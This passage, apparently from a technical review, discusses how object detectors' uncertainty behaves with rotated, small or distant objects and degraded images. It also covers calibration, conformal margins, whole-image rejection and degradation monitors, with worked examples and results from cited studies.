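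That last mistake shows why these tests don't apply directly to detectors. An upside-down "6" looks like a "9", so rotating it changes the answer a person would give, whereas an upside-down car is still a car. A digit classifier must also choose one of ten digits, while a detector can output nothing or get an object's box wrong. The plain background behind a digit looks the same at any angle, but rotating a street photograph can put the sky at the side.

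### Headings in lidar maps

Wirges, Reith-Braun and colleagues (2019), in *Capturing Object Detection Uncertainty in Multi-Layer Grid Maps*, tested a detector and estimated its aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. They converted KITTI's lidar measurements into overhead maps whose cells record properties such as the height and intensity of the reflections. The detector outputs each object's angle φ as sin 2φ and cos 2φ. Doubling the angle gives the same values to cars facing forwards and backwards, which have identical boxes.

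One study estimated epistemic uncertainty with 15 passes of MC dropout and trained the network to output aleatoric uncertainty. It compared both with the difference between an object's heading and the nearer of 0° and 90°, which can be at most 45°. Epistemic uncertainty about the angle grew roughly linearly with this difference, while aleatoric uncertainty grew more slowly. Epistemic uncertainty was also higher at headings with fewer training examples, and most of the examples had headings near 0° or 90°.

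This agrees with the prediction that rotation mainly raises epistemic uncertainty, and is the most direct evidence for that prediction in a detector. The match with training examples doesn't prove that their scarcity causes the rise, because diagonal objects may also be harder to represent on a square grid. Retraining on randomly rotated maps would help test this, since most of the rise should disappear if scarcity is the cause.

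Measuring from the nearer of two angles also treats 0° and 90° alike. Yet Wirges and colleagues cite cars at right angles to the driving direction as examples of large uncertainty, which they attribute to the rarity of such cars in the data. The low end of the line therefore mixes a common heading with a rarer one.

The study's results on errors are less encouraging. False detections, with an IoU below 0.1, had no higher epistemic uncertainty about the box than poorly placed boxes did, though their aleatoric uncertainty was very high. Wirges and colleagues don't divide this result by heading, so it's unclear from this result whether uncertainty identifies the wrong boxes among diagonal cars. They think MC dropout underestimated epistemic uncertainty, because badly placed objects often fell outside the area that should have contained them. The number of training examples may also explain part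 of the change they saw with distance.

### Tests on photographs

Most published tests on rotated photographs, unusual poses or tilted cameras measure only accuracy, and none seems to report uncertainty separately for correct and false detections. Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues calculated AUROC for new datasets, but no one has done the same for new angles. Sahu and colleagues changed the colours of objects but not their angles.

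*ContextShift* includes the most careful test of rotated objects. It cuts one object out of a COCO photograph, fills the hole, and puts the object back in the same place at another angle. Across 1,582 images and five detectors, the number of missed objects rose by 93.5% on average, and by 62% to 147% depending on the detector. The number of detections fell by 30.2%, and false detections rose by only 6.1%.

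The editing probably explains little of this. Moving an object without turning it requires the same cutting and filling, yet detectors kept 94% of their average precision after a move, compared with 57% after a rotation. Rotation mainly made boxes disappear, and an average over the remaining boxes would hide that.

Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026), in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, studied construction workers who kneel or bend. They rendered the same simulated scenes with people standing and with those people in poses taken from real images. A YOLO11 detector detected about 17 percentage points fewer of the posed people. Since a kneeling person is shorter in the image, they repeated the test on 130 people with the heights matched. The gap was 29 points before matching, 18 when they shrank the standing figures and 25 when they enlarged the posed ones. They had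 fine-tuned the detector on only 200 images, so a detector trained on more varied images might do better.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that filtering data by uncertainty can make some poses less familiar to a detector. Their data pipeline estimates the position of each person's joints and discards people whose estimates are too uncertain. Depending on which of four checks was used to identify low poses, people in those poses passed the filter only 26% to 66% as often as others. The checks can misjudge poses, and the filter uses uncertainty about joints rather than about detections. But if engineers train the next detector on the remaining data, it will have even fewer examples of kneeling workers to learn from. They recommend keeping a valid box even when the pose estimate fails.

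*RECO* (2026) reports the accuracy of three-dimensional detectors after small changes in the pitch and roll of roadside cameras. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) uses camera roll to imitate an aircraft banking on its approach to a runway, and combines this roll with changes in contrast. The same design could show whether two mild changes together raise uncertainty more than either does alone.

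*RiO-DETRv2* (2026) examines uncertainty in a detector with rotated boxes. It compares the entropy of the predicted box edges with the actual error on 114,229 detections, but only on those that matched an object with an IoU of at least 0.5. The comparison therefore leaves out false detections, and it doesn't test unfamiliar angles.

The clearest figures on confidence in sideways photographs come from networks that reconstruct a scene in three dimensions from several photographs. In *Which Way Is Up?*, Shi and Gong (2026) turned three of the twelve photographs in each set by 90° and tested five such networks. All five became less accurate at working out where the cameras had been. The two that lost the most accuracy gave a turned photograph lower confidence than an upright one from the same set in only 70% and 62% of comparisons, against 50% by chance.

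These percentages are equivalent to AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.62 for distinguishing turned photographs from upright ones, not wrong results from correct ones. They also concern confidence, not disagreement between several networks. Turned input is common, though, because many cameras store upright portrait photographs sideways, with a tag that records how to turn them, and the official loading programs for four of the five networks ignored this tag. A detector whose software does the same would receive a sideways image of the street even though the photographer held the camera correctly and the picture looks upright on screen.

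## Small and distant objects

Rotating an object preserves nearly all the information about it in an image, but distance removes most of that information. Many detectors are nevertheless trained on distant objects, because almost every street photograph contains some. A detector can therefore be uncertain about a distant pedestrian even when similar pedestrians are common in its training data.

### How distance reduces the evidence

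In a simple camera model, an object of height H at distance Z has a height in the image of

h = f H / Z

where f is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall spans 85 pixels at 20 metres and 17 pixels at 100 metres. If the person is half a metre wide, the width shrinks from 25 pixels to 5. The box then covers 85 pixels instead of 2,125, so five times the distance leaves a twenty-fifth of the evidence.

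The detector then reduces the resolution further. The YOLOv3 network that Kraus and Dietmayer used predicts boxes on three grids with cells 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide. The same person covers this many cells (width × height):

| Cell width | Person at 20 m | Person at 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 3.1 × 10.6 | 0.6 × 2.1 |
| 16 pixels | 1.6 × 5.3 | 0.3 × 1.1 |
| 32 pixels | 0.8 × 2.7 | 0.2 × 0.5 |

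At 100 metres, a person covers only about two cells of even the finest grid, and both cells also contain some of the street. The early layers process the image at a higher resolution, so the network can pass on some finer detail, but not much, since the person's head is only two or three pixels tall.

### Missing detail or missing examples

A person 100 metres away might be only 17 pixels tall in an image. More training images can teach a detector how often a shape that small is a person and how often it is a post, but not how to tell the two apart if they look the same at that size. The remaining uncertainty is mostly aleatoric, unless the detector was trained on close-ups and is also uncertain because such small shapes are unfamiliar.

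Annotators, like detectors, have trouble with small objects. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compares original labels with checked ones and counts 17,371 missing boxes, of which only 3,579 are for objects at least 25 pixels tall and 944 for those above 40 pixels. Nearly 80% of the overlooked objects were therefore less than 25 pixels tall, like the person at 100 metres. Missing labels in the training data train the detector to treat distant people as background, and missing labels in the test data can make a correct box look like a confident mistake.

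Existing labels can also be imprecise. Meyer and Thakurdesai (2019), in *Learning an Uncertainty-Aware Object Detector for Autonomous Driving*, list label noise and incomplete sensor data among the causes of aleatoric uncertainty. They trained a lidar detector to treat each label as a range of possible positions. To estimate the range, they collected all the laser points that fell on an object while it was in view and compared the outline of these points with the labelled box. The version with the best average accuracy assumed an uncertainty for vehicle labels of 1 centimetre if the outline filled the box, 5 centimetres if the outline and box had an IoU of 0.5, and 2 metres if their IoU was 0.

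With Meyer and Thakurdesai's method, average precision rose from 61.9% to 64.8% for bikes, but only from 85.3% to 85.7% for vehicles. They don't break the results down by distance, but a car that stays far away usually reflects few laser points, often from one side only, so the method would tend to treat its label as imprecise.

### Uncertainty and distance in lidar maps

In the overhead lidar maps of Wirges and colleagues, unlike in a photograph, an object's apparent size doesn't change with distance. A car covers the same number of map cells at 10 metres as at 50, but fewer laser reflections fall on it at 50.

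Epistemic uncertainty was very high close to the sensor and fell steeply towards 20 metres. Beyond 40 metres, epistemic uncertainty about an object's position rose again. Wirges and colleagues link both results to the number of training examples, which was small near the sensor and fell at long range.

The high uncertainty near the sensor is good evidence for this explanation. Nearby cars return the most reflections, so a lack of reflections can't be the cause, although some nearby cars may be partly outside the sensor's view. The rise beyond 40 metres is harder to interpret because training examples and reflections both become rarer there.

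Wirges and colleagues found that aleatoric uncertainty was much higher than epistemic uncertainty and depended more on distance. Aleatoric uncertainty in an object's position and angle increased at distances beyond 20 metres, while uncertainty in its length and width began to increase further away. They attribute the rise for position and angle to the small number of reflections per object. Aleatoric uncertainty was also high very close to the sensor, which they attribute to a lack of training examples rather than noise. A high value therefore doesn't prove that the sensor data are poor.

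In their review, Feng and colleagues use a distant object with few lidar reflections as an example of high aleatoric uncertainty. Their earlier lidar detector also gave high aleatoric uncertainty for distant and partly hidden vehicles. The grid-map results are consistent with this, but they also show epistemic uncertainty that depends on which distances the training data cover.

Both findings come from particular sensors and datasets. A warehouse robot's training images might contain many objects at 3 metres and hardly any at 40, so its epistemic uncertainty should be low for near objects and high for distant ones. A camera also loses detail differently from a lidar, so the distances at which the uncertainty curves change direction for one don't apply to the other.

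### The same error on a large and a small box

Suppose a detector places a square box 2 pixels too far right and 2 pixels too low. If the box is 100 pixels wide, its overlap with the correct box is 98 × 98 = 9,604 square pixels, and the IoU is 9,604 / 10,396 = 0.92. If it is 10 pixels wide, the overlap is 8 × 8 = 64 and the IoU is 64 / 136 = 0.47. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the large detection counts as correct and the small one counts as a false positive.

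A square box can shift by about 18% of its width both horizontally and vertically before its IoU with the label falls below 0.5. That is 18 pixels for a box 100 pixels wide and 1.8 pixels for one 10 pixels wide. At a threshold of 0.75, the limits are 7.4 and 0.74 pixels, and few annotators can place a box to within 0.74 pixels. Many detections of small objects that are counted as false may therefore be boxes on real objects, with errors no larger than those in the labels.

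*Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), which studies people who appear tiny in infrared drone images, bases its calibration method on the normalised Wasserstein distance (NWD) instead. NWD treats each box as a bell-shaped distribution and measures the distance between the two distributions. For two boxes of equal size, it depends only on the distance between their centres, so the 2-pixel shift gives the same value for the large and small boxes.

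This choice can change a detector's measured calibration error even if its boxes and scores stay the same. *Correctness Metric Matters* also finds that the error depends on the unit it is averaged over. If each image counts equally, for instance, a lone person in a field has as much influence as a crowd of forty.

### Dividing by box size

Uncertainty in pixels, like error in pixels, is hard to compare between large and small objects. A standard deviation of 2 pixels is 2% of the width of a box 100 pixels wide and 20% of the width of a box 10 pixels wide. The usual remedy is to divide horizontal uncertainty by the box's width and vertical uncertainty by its height.

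For objects of the same real size, dividing the spread by the object's size in the image is equivalent to measuring it in metres. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, one pixel represents 2 centimetres at 20 metres and 10 centimetres at 100 metres. A spread of 2 pixels is therefore 4 centimetres for a person at 20 metres and 20 centimetres for a person at 100 metres. The equivalence doesn't hold between classes, because 10% of a bus's size is a much greater length than 10% of a child's.

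Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming the Limitations of Localization Uncertainty*, tested this division on a camera detector that outputs its own aleatoric box uncertainty. The uncertainties were much too high at first, with 99% of the true values falling within one standard deviation of the prediction instead of the expected 68%. To correct this, they fitted a non-decreasing function that converts predicted uncertainty into typical error. Large boxes strongly influence such a fit because squaring makes a 20-pixel error count 400 times as much as a 1-pixel error.

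On KITTI, the correction reduced the calibration error from 0.384 to 0.032 with pixel values and to 0.027 with values divided by box size. On BDD100K, the error fell from 0.323 to 0.027 and 0.018, respectively. Dividing by box size reduced the error by a further factor of six on small objects, two on medium ones and three on large ones. The improvement is more modest in the pooled figures, probably in part because errors for different sizes can cancel out.

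These size groups follow the COCO definition, in which a small object covers at most 32 × 32 pixels and a large one more than 96 × 96. The person in the example counts as small from about 29 metres. A result for small objects can therefore combine people at 30 metres with people at 100 metres, who cover less than a tenth as many pixels.

Dividing uncertainties by box size doesn't always make them comparable. Kraus and Dietmayer's network predicts the logarithm of a box's width relative to its anchor, so a standard deviation of 0.1 means roughly 10% of the width at any size. Its uncertainties still weren't comparable between anchors. Kraus and Dietmayer describe the detector as nine models that share most of their weights.

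Dividing uncertainty by box size can make it rise as objects get smaller, because a constant spread of 2 pixels is a larger percentage of a smaller box. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues found that aleatoric uncertainty was higher for objects that were smaller in the image, on both datasets. They average the uncertainty over the four box coordinates, and in one illustration they also divide it by the box's width and height. If they did the same before comparing sizes, part of the trend comes from the division.

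One study uses an object's area in the image as a stand-in for distance, but some nearby objects are small too. Its BDD100K detector gave traffic lights and signs about twice the average uncertainty of other classes, which may have more to do with the class than with distance.

### Margins that cover small boxes too easily

Another way to compare uncertainty estimates across object sizes is to check how often the true box lies within the stated uncertainty. In *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024), intervals based on the spread of an ensemble of five Faster R-CNN detectors contained all four true edges for 21% of the objects in COCO, against a target of 90%.

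Conformal prediction corrects a detector's box uncertainty using labelled images that the detector has not trained on. It measures how far the predicted edges are from the true ones, finds a margin that would have covered the desired share of true edges, and adds this margin to every new box. If the new images resemble the labelled ones, the boxes will reach the desired coverage on average, but not necessarily for each object size.

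On BDD100K, a fixed margin met the 90% coverage target overall and covered small objects well, but it covered far too few large ones. Margins that grew with ensemble disagreement gave more even coverage across sizes, but the intervals were slightly wider on average.

High coverage of small objects is not very informative when the margin is fixed. For Faster R-CNN on COCO, the average interval for an edge was 55 pixels wide, or about 28 pixels on each side. The test includes only detections with an IoU of at least 0.5. If the true box is 10 pixels wide, the left and right edges of such a detection can't be more than 10 pixels off. A margin of 28 pixels therefore always covers the true left and right edges, but the interval for the left edge extends well past the right edge.

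Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, scaled the margin by the detector's aleatoric uncertainty instead of an ensemble's disagreement. They divided each error on the labelled images by the predicted standard deviation σ, found the required quantile q of these ratios, and used q × σ as the margin for a new box. This needs only one pass of the detector. The average IoU between the true box and the box with its margin was:

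| Test images | Fixed margin | Margin scaled by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 75.0% | 80.4% |
| BDD100K | 43.2% | 46.2% |
| CODA, detector trained on BDD100K | 44.8% | 50.6% |

Coverage fell by two or three percentage points but stayed at 70% or more, above the guaranteed 60%. The aleatoric output therefore contains useful information about how far off a box is likely to be, even in CODA's unusual scenes. But pixel errors tend to grow with box size, so a margin proportional to the box's width, such as 5%, might also do better than a fixed one. Ries and colleagues don't test such a margin or divide their results by box size, so it's unclear how much information the uncertainty adds beyond the size of the box.

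### All small detections, or only the wrong ones?

Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues found higher average aleatoric uncertainty on false detections than on correct ones in every class. They also found it on small objects, which are harder to detect, so the first result may partly follow from the second. Pooling the sizes can then inflate the AUROC, as pooling dry and rainy weather did for the invented detector A. Suppose another detector produces these results:

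| | Correct | False | Uncertainty of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large detections | 90 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Small detections | 50 | 50 | 0.3 |

The AUROC is 0.74 over all 200 detections but 0.5 within each size group. An uncertainty limit of 0.2 removes 50 of the 60 false detections, but it also removes all 50 correct detections of small objects. A minimum box height would remove the same detections without an uncertainty estimate.

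A useful test would therefore calculate the AUROC within narrow size groups and compare how well uncertainty and box height rank errors. No published camera study seems to have done this for epistemic uncertainty. Researchers could make matched pairs by shrinking photographs to a fifth of their width and height, which would reduce the 85-pixel person to 17 pixels and keep the labels accurate. Real distance would be somewhat harder for the detector, because shrinking averages out sensor noise and adds no haze.

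The closest measurements are of confidence scores. *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (2026) examines detection of objects that the user names in words instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. Finding half of the small objects required a score threshold of 0.129, 3.7 times lower than for large objects. Correct detections of small objects therefore often had low confidence, so low confidence did not reliably indicate an error.

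Raising the scores of small and medium objects reduced their ECE from 0.102 to 0.047 for small objects and from 0.079 to 0.040 for medium ones. But in a test on 79 combinations of image and class with both small and large objects, average precision fell from 0.500 to 0.476, because more false detections of small objects moved up the ranking. The correction doesn't change the order of detections of small objects relative to each other, so it can't help distinguish false ones from correct ones.

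A separate threshold for small objects, even when chosen using the correct labels, raised their F1 score by only 0.001, compared with a gain of 0.102 for large objects. An overly strict threshold therefore doesn't fully explain the low scores of small objects. At the threshold of 0.129, half of them still have no matching detection, like the distant pedestrian that EvCenterNet missed, and ranking the remaining boxes differently can't locate them.

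## Missed objects and uncertainty about the whole image

When a detector misses an object, it draws no box and so gives no uncertainty estimate for that object. Some researchers have therefore tried to judge the image as a whole, but how unusual an image looks does not reliably predict whether the detector will fail on it.

### Ten objects on a rainy street

Suppose a detector finds all ten road users on a street in clear weather. Take one minus the confidence score as the uncertainty of each box. In heavy rain, the detector finds only the three nearest:

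| | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Uncertainty of each of the three nearest | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Uncertainty of each of the other seven | 0.30 | no box |
| Average uncertainty over the boxes | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The average uncertainty fell by more than a third because the most uncertain boxes disappeared, even though every remaining box became more uncertain. All three boxes are correct, so there are no false detections that high uncertainty could help identify.

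If each missed object counted as an uncertainty of 1, the average in the rain would be (3 × 0.15 + 7) / 10 = 0.745. Researchers can do this calculation with labelled images, but a car on the road has no labels to show that there are ten objects to find.

Labels also make it possible to choose an accuracy measure that includes the missed objects. Kemal Oksuz, Tom Joy and Puneet Dokania favour the localisation-recall-precision error (LRP) over average precision in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*:

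LRP = (false detections + missed objects + Σ (1 − q)) / (false detections + missed objects + correct detections)

The sum is over the correct detections, each with q = (IoU − t) / (1 − t), where t is the IoU threshold. This makes q 0 for a box that only just counts as correct and 1 for a perfect box. If t is 0.5 and every box in the example has an IoU of 0.8, q is 0.6. The error is then 10 × 0.4 / 10 = 0.40 in clear weather and (7 + 3 × 0.4) / 10 = 0.82 in the rain.

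### Accepting or rejecting the image

Oksuz and colleagues propose a task called self-aware object detection. For each image, the detector outputs its usual boxes plus a decision to accept or reject the whole image. A rejected image can go to a person. On accepted images, the confidence scores must be calibrated for both the class and the fit of the box.

The test uses these images:

| Test images | Number | Correct decision |
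|---|---|---|
| In-distribution: photographs with objects of the trained classes | 45,000 | accept |
| Shifted: the same photographs with mild or medium artificial alterations | 45,000 at each level | accept |
| Shifted: the same photographs with severe alterations | 45,000 | either |
| Unknown objects: photographs with no object of the trained classes | 110,000 | reject |

Each shifted photograph has one of 15 alterations, such as fog, blur or noise. A detector may reject the severe versions without penalty because they may no longer be clear enough for it to detect anything. Even the unaltered photographs come from a different dataset than the training images, so a detector trained on nuImages, for instance, has to accept street scenes from BDD100K.

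The DAQ is a combined score for all three kinds of images. It makes detectors easy to rank, but a bad score doesn't show whether the detector accepted the wrong images or placed bad boxes on the right ones.

The method calculates an image's uncertainty by subtracting each box's score from one, for up to 100 boxes, and averaging the three lowest values. For Faster R-CNN trained on COCO, this average separated in-distribution photographs from those with unknown objects with an AUROC of 0.94. The average over all boxes reached only 0.84, because most of the 100 boxes are noise. The sum did far worse than chance, at 0.21.

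The AUROC of 0.94 also depends on which unknown objects the test includes. It was 0.998 for pictures of house numbers and 0.98 for plants and animals, but 0.84 for everyday photographs from the same collection as the in-distribution images. A driver is more likely to encounter objects like those in the everyday photographs.

The method also needs an uncertainty limit above which it rejects an image, but engineers may have no unfamiliar images for setting that limit. Oksuz and colleagues make substitutes by blacking out every labelled object in the validation images. They then choose the limit that gives the highest harmonic mean of two rates, the share of originals accepted and the share of blacked-out copies rejected. A limit that accepted every image would have rates of 1 and 0, which give a harmonic mean of 0 rather than the ordinary mean of 0.5.

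The method gives an image a low uncertainty if it contains a few objects that the detector recognises easily. In the ten-object example, the average of the three lowest uncertainties rises only from 0.10 to 0.15, so the detector would almost certainly accept the rainy image. It might reject a clear photograph of an empty road, because no box has a high score.

The top-three rule is much better at detecting that familiar objects are absent than at detecting that the image has got worse, and tests on degraded images also support this. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule to other detectors to try to separate clean COCO photographs from artificially degraded copies. The best version based on confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.53 at the mildest of five levels of degradation and 0.78 at the strongest. The rule is still of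 some use when conditions change, since Oksuz and colleagues found that image uncertainty rose with the severity of the alterations and that accuracy fell as uncertainty rose.

### Measuring how degraded an image is

The method that Becker and colleagues propose ignores the boxes and examines the detector's internal features instead. A small additional network learns to arrange images by the type and strength of their degradation. They call this arrangement a degradation manifold. The detector itself stays unchanged in the main experiments. The method works as follows:

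1. Take feature maps from several layers of the detector and condense them into one vector per image, scaled to length 1.
2. Apply the same random sequence of alterations, such as blur followed by compression, to two different photographs. Train the additional network to give these two similar vectors and to give differently altered photographs different ones.
3. Average the vectors of clean training images to get a reference vector μ.
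4. For a new image with vector z, compute the score S = 1 − z · μ. It is 0 if z points in the same direction as μ and grows as the directions diverge.
5. Give a warning if S exceeds a limit, chosen so that only a set share of clean images exceeds it.

The two photographs in step 2 show different scenes and share only their degradation, so the network can't match them by content. Training also includes copies with further reduced resolution, so the network must learn to distinguish small differences in quality.

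The main test mixed alterations from a standard set of 19, including noise, blur, fog, snow and spatter on the lens. They differ from the training alterations in their details, though both sets contain blur, noise and compression. The AUROC for separating clean from degraded COCO images was:

| Method | Mildest level | Middle level | Strongest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-three confidence scores, RetinaNet | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
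| BRISQUE, a standard measure of image quality | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Classifier trained on clean and degraded images | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Degradation manifold, YOLOv10 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

BRISQUE uses only the image's pixels, not the detector's output, yet it indicated degradation better than the detector's own confidence scores did. The simple classifier uses the same features and degraded training images as the manifold and scores only 3 to 7 points lower. Most of the advantage over confidence scores therefore comes from training on degraded images, and the manifold adds a smaller improvement.

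Real rain was harder. These are the AUROCs for separating rainy from clear street images, with and without artificial weather in the training:

| Real images | Without artificial weather | With artificial weather |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing Through Fog, heavy rain | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| BDD100K, heavy rain | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| DSERT-RoLL, heavy rain | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| DSERT-RoLL, light rain | 0.60 | 0.78 |

Artificial weather clearly helped, even though the standard set of alterations includes fog, frost and snow but not rain. Becker and colleagues removed ambiguous images, such as those showing only a wet road, from the first two datasets by hand, so these results apply to obvious rain. Rainy and clear images also come from different scenes, which may explain some of the separation.

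In the ten-object example, the score S could rise even though the three remaining boxes look fine, because S doesn't depend on the boxes. But you couldn't tell from S whether the detector had missed seven objects or none.

### Estimating the share of missed objects

Three of the same researchers, Becker, Weiss and Hübner, have tried to estimate how well the detector is working. In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026), they predict its recall and its number of false detections from a single unlabelled image. They abbreviate the method as DOBI.

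They altered 7,836 COCO training photographs of people in 17 ways, at the three strongest of five levels, which gave 18 conditions including the clean photographs. They ran a small, unchanged YOLOv10 detector on all the images and recorded its recall, precision and false detections for each condition at every confidence threshold. They then trained a small network to predict the curves for an image's condition from the detector's features, without giving it the type of alteration as input.

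For a new image, DOBI outputs a set of curves. They might show that, in conditions like those in the image, a threshold of 0.26 finds half of the people, while a threshold of 0.10 finds more of them but also produces more false detections. The software can then set a threshold to suit the conditions.

On 1,650 other photographs, altered in the same ways, the predicted precision-recall curves were off by 0.054 on average. Always predicting the average curve gave an error of 0.128. The effect on detection was smaller:

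| How the threshold was chosen | Average F1 over the 18 conditions |
|---|---|
| Best threshold for clean images | 0.641 |
| One threshold for average conditions | 0.654 |
| DOBI, a new threshold for each image | 0.660 |
| Best possible threshold for each condition | 0.662 |

DOBI came very close to the best possible result, but about two thirds of its gain over the clean-image threshold came from lowering the threshold, which a fixed setting could also do. Over all test images, DOBI raised recall from 51% to 57% but also raised false detections per image from 0.15 to 0.33. Most of the people missed at the clean-image threshold were still missed, though DOBI estimates how many people were likely missed.

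This estimate applies to a type of condition rather than a particular street scene. Using one threshold for all images in a condition worked as well as choosing one for each image. In the ten-object example, DOBI might predict that the detector usually finds 40% of objects in such rain, but it couldn't show that the detector missed seven objects in this image, or where they are.

The predictions are also less reliable for alterations that were absent from training. Becker, Weiss and Hübner tested this by leaving out one alteration at a time. For Gaussian noise, the error of the predicted precision-recall curve was 0.085, still far lower than the average curve's 0.229. For glass blur, which distorts an image as if through textured glass, the error was 0.161, higher than the average curve's 0.099. A system that relied on DOBI in a new kind of weather could get a confident but wrong estimate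 of how much it was missing.

DOBI was also trained on real BDD100K images, grouped by street type and by day or night. For vehicles, the average curve error was 0.031, compared with 0.037 for a version that used only image brightness. Choosing thresholds with DOBI raised F1 by only 0.005. None of these tests isolates glare, and rain appears only as part of the mixed weather in BDD100K.

### Unusual images on which the detector still works

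Comparing the two methods' results for the same alterations shows how poorly the visibility of a change can match its harm. The first column of figures is the AUROC with which the degradation manifold recognised altered COCO images at the three strongest levels. The second is the F1 score of DOBI's person detector, which was 0.862 on clean images:

| Alteration | AUROC for recognising it | F1 with the clean-image threshold |
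|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.834 |
| Fog | 0.99 | 0.810 |
| Defocus blur | above 0.99 | 0.693 |
| Gaussian noise | above 0.99 | 0.441 |
| Pixelation | above 0.99 | 0.354 |

Fog and pixelation are almost equally easy to recognise, but fog lowered the detector's F1 by 5 points and pixelation lowered it by 51. The figures come from separate experiments, and those in the last column cover only people, but these facts alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

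Becker and colleagues examined the same relationship for 24 alterations at five levels. The rank correlation between how well an alteration could be recognised using the manifold and how much it reduced accuracy was 0.85, so more recognisable alterations were usually more harmful. The ordinary correlation was only 0.41, because the AUROC can't rise much above 0.99 while accuracy can keep falling. They describe the score as a warning about the image, not a prediction of failure.

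Real rain can be unusual without doing much harm to detection. Becker, Weiss and Hübner ran their COCO-trained detector on BDD100K and measured how far its vehicle curves in each kind of weather were from its clear-day curves. The distance was 0.50 for daytime rain, barely above the 0.44 by which two samples from the same weather could differ, and 1.88 for clear nights. Using a special threshold for daytime rain didn't improve F1.

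The degradation manifold separated heavy rain from clear weather in the same dataset with an AUROC of 0.89. A car that slowed down whenever such a monitor detected rain might therefore do so on many images where its detector was working normally. However, the rainy daytime images include light rain, so they don't show that the detector works in heavy rain. People who label real rainy images may also overlook objects hidden by the rain, which would make the detector's recall look better than it is.

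Conversely, a detector can miss a half-hidden child on a sunny day, when the image quality would give no warning.

### Can a single box be out-of-distribution?

Oksuz and colleagues chose to judge whole images partly because they object to testing whether single detections are out-of-distribution. Suppose a detector trained on cars and people puts a box labelled "person" on a postbox. Postboxes are not labelled in the training images, but hundreds of them may appear in the background. There is then no clear basis for calling the postbox in- or out-of-distribution unless someone has labelled every pixel of those images. They also criticise such tests for being too small, as they typically use only 1,000 to 2,000 unfamiliar images.

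Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (2022) use this kind of test in *SAFE*. Their method crops the features of each detected box from four layers of the detector and passes them to a small network, which outputs a score for how unfamiliar the object is. To train this network without unfamiliar objects, they change each pixel of the training images slightly in the direction that most increases the detector's loss. The network learns to distinguish the features of these altered objects from those of the originals, and the detector needs no retraining.

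SAFE, applied to a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K, reached an AUROC of 0.89 on photographs from COCO and 0.95 on photographs from OpenImages. Both sets excluded the detector's classes. When the threshold accepted 95% of the detections on familiar images, it also accepted 33% of those on COCO and 16% of those on OpenImages. VOS, an earlier method that requires retraining, unlike SAFE, accepted 44% and 36%.

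Excluding the known classes from the unfamiliar photographs answers half of the objection. Every detection on those photographs must then be wrong, whatever the background of the training images contained. But the test still counts every detection on a BDD100K image as familiar, so if SAFE flags a false "person" detection on a postbox there, the benchmark counts that flag as a mistake.

The case for judging each box separately is that most street images mix familiar and unfamiliar objects. Under the rules of Oksuz and colleagues, an image of nine cars and a deer is in-distribution because it contains cars, so the detector should accept it. A wrong label on the deer would lower the detector's accuracy, but the driver would get no warning from the decision about the whole image. SAFE could flag the deer without flagging the cars.

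The objection is a convincing criticism of the benchmarks, but not a reason to give up warnings on single boxes. Checking each box against the labels avoids the problem. It would also show whether SAFE works in changed weather, since Wilson and colleagues tested it only on unknown classes. SAFE might flag a correctly detected car because rain has changed the car's features. It also judges only the boxes the detector produces, so it cannot warn about the deer if the detector puts no box on it.

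### What a warning is good for

A warning about one box lets a car respond to that specific detection. The car can check the doubtful "person" against its radar data, wait for the next few images, or leave more room on that side. If the warning is a false alarm, checking again takes only a fraction of a second, but deleting the box of a real person has much worse consequences.

An image with more detections is more likely to contain a false alarm. If a limit wrongly flags 5% of correct detections, as in the SAFE test, and these errors occur independently, an image with ten correct detections has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of at least one false alarm. A car that braked for every flagged box would therefore brake needlessly too often to be usable.

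A warning about the whole image can cover objects the detector missed, although it doesn't identify them. In response, the car can slow down, rely more on other sensors or hand control to a person. Becker and colleagues also suggest taking the image again, correcting it before detection or switching to another model. These responses affect everything the car does, so a false alarm is usually more disruptive than one on a single box. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of clear images and the car slows down each time, it drives more slowly than necessary for three minutes in every hour of clear conditions.

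When bad conditions are rare, most warnings can be false even if the monitor is fairly good. For example, a monitor might flag 80% of images taken in heavy rain and 5% of clear ones. If 20 of 1,000 images are rainy and the rest are clear, it flags 16 rainy images and 49 clear ones, so about three quarters of its warnings are false. A driver who had to take over at every warning would soon stop trusting the monitor.

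The downside also depends on whether the car keeps the boxes. A car that slows down because of a warning can still use them, but rejecting the image discards every detection. On the rainy street with ten road users, the car would lose the only three it had found.
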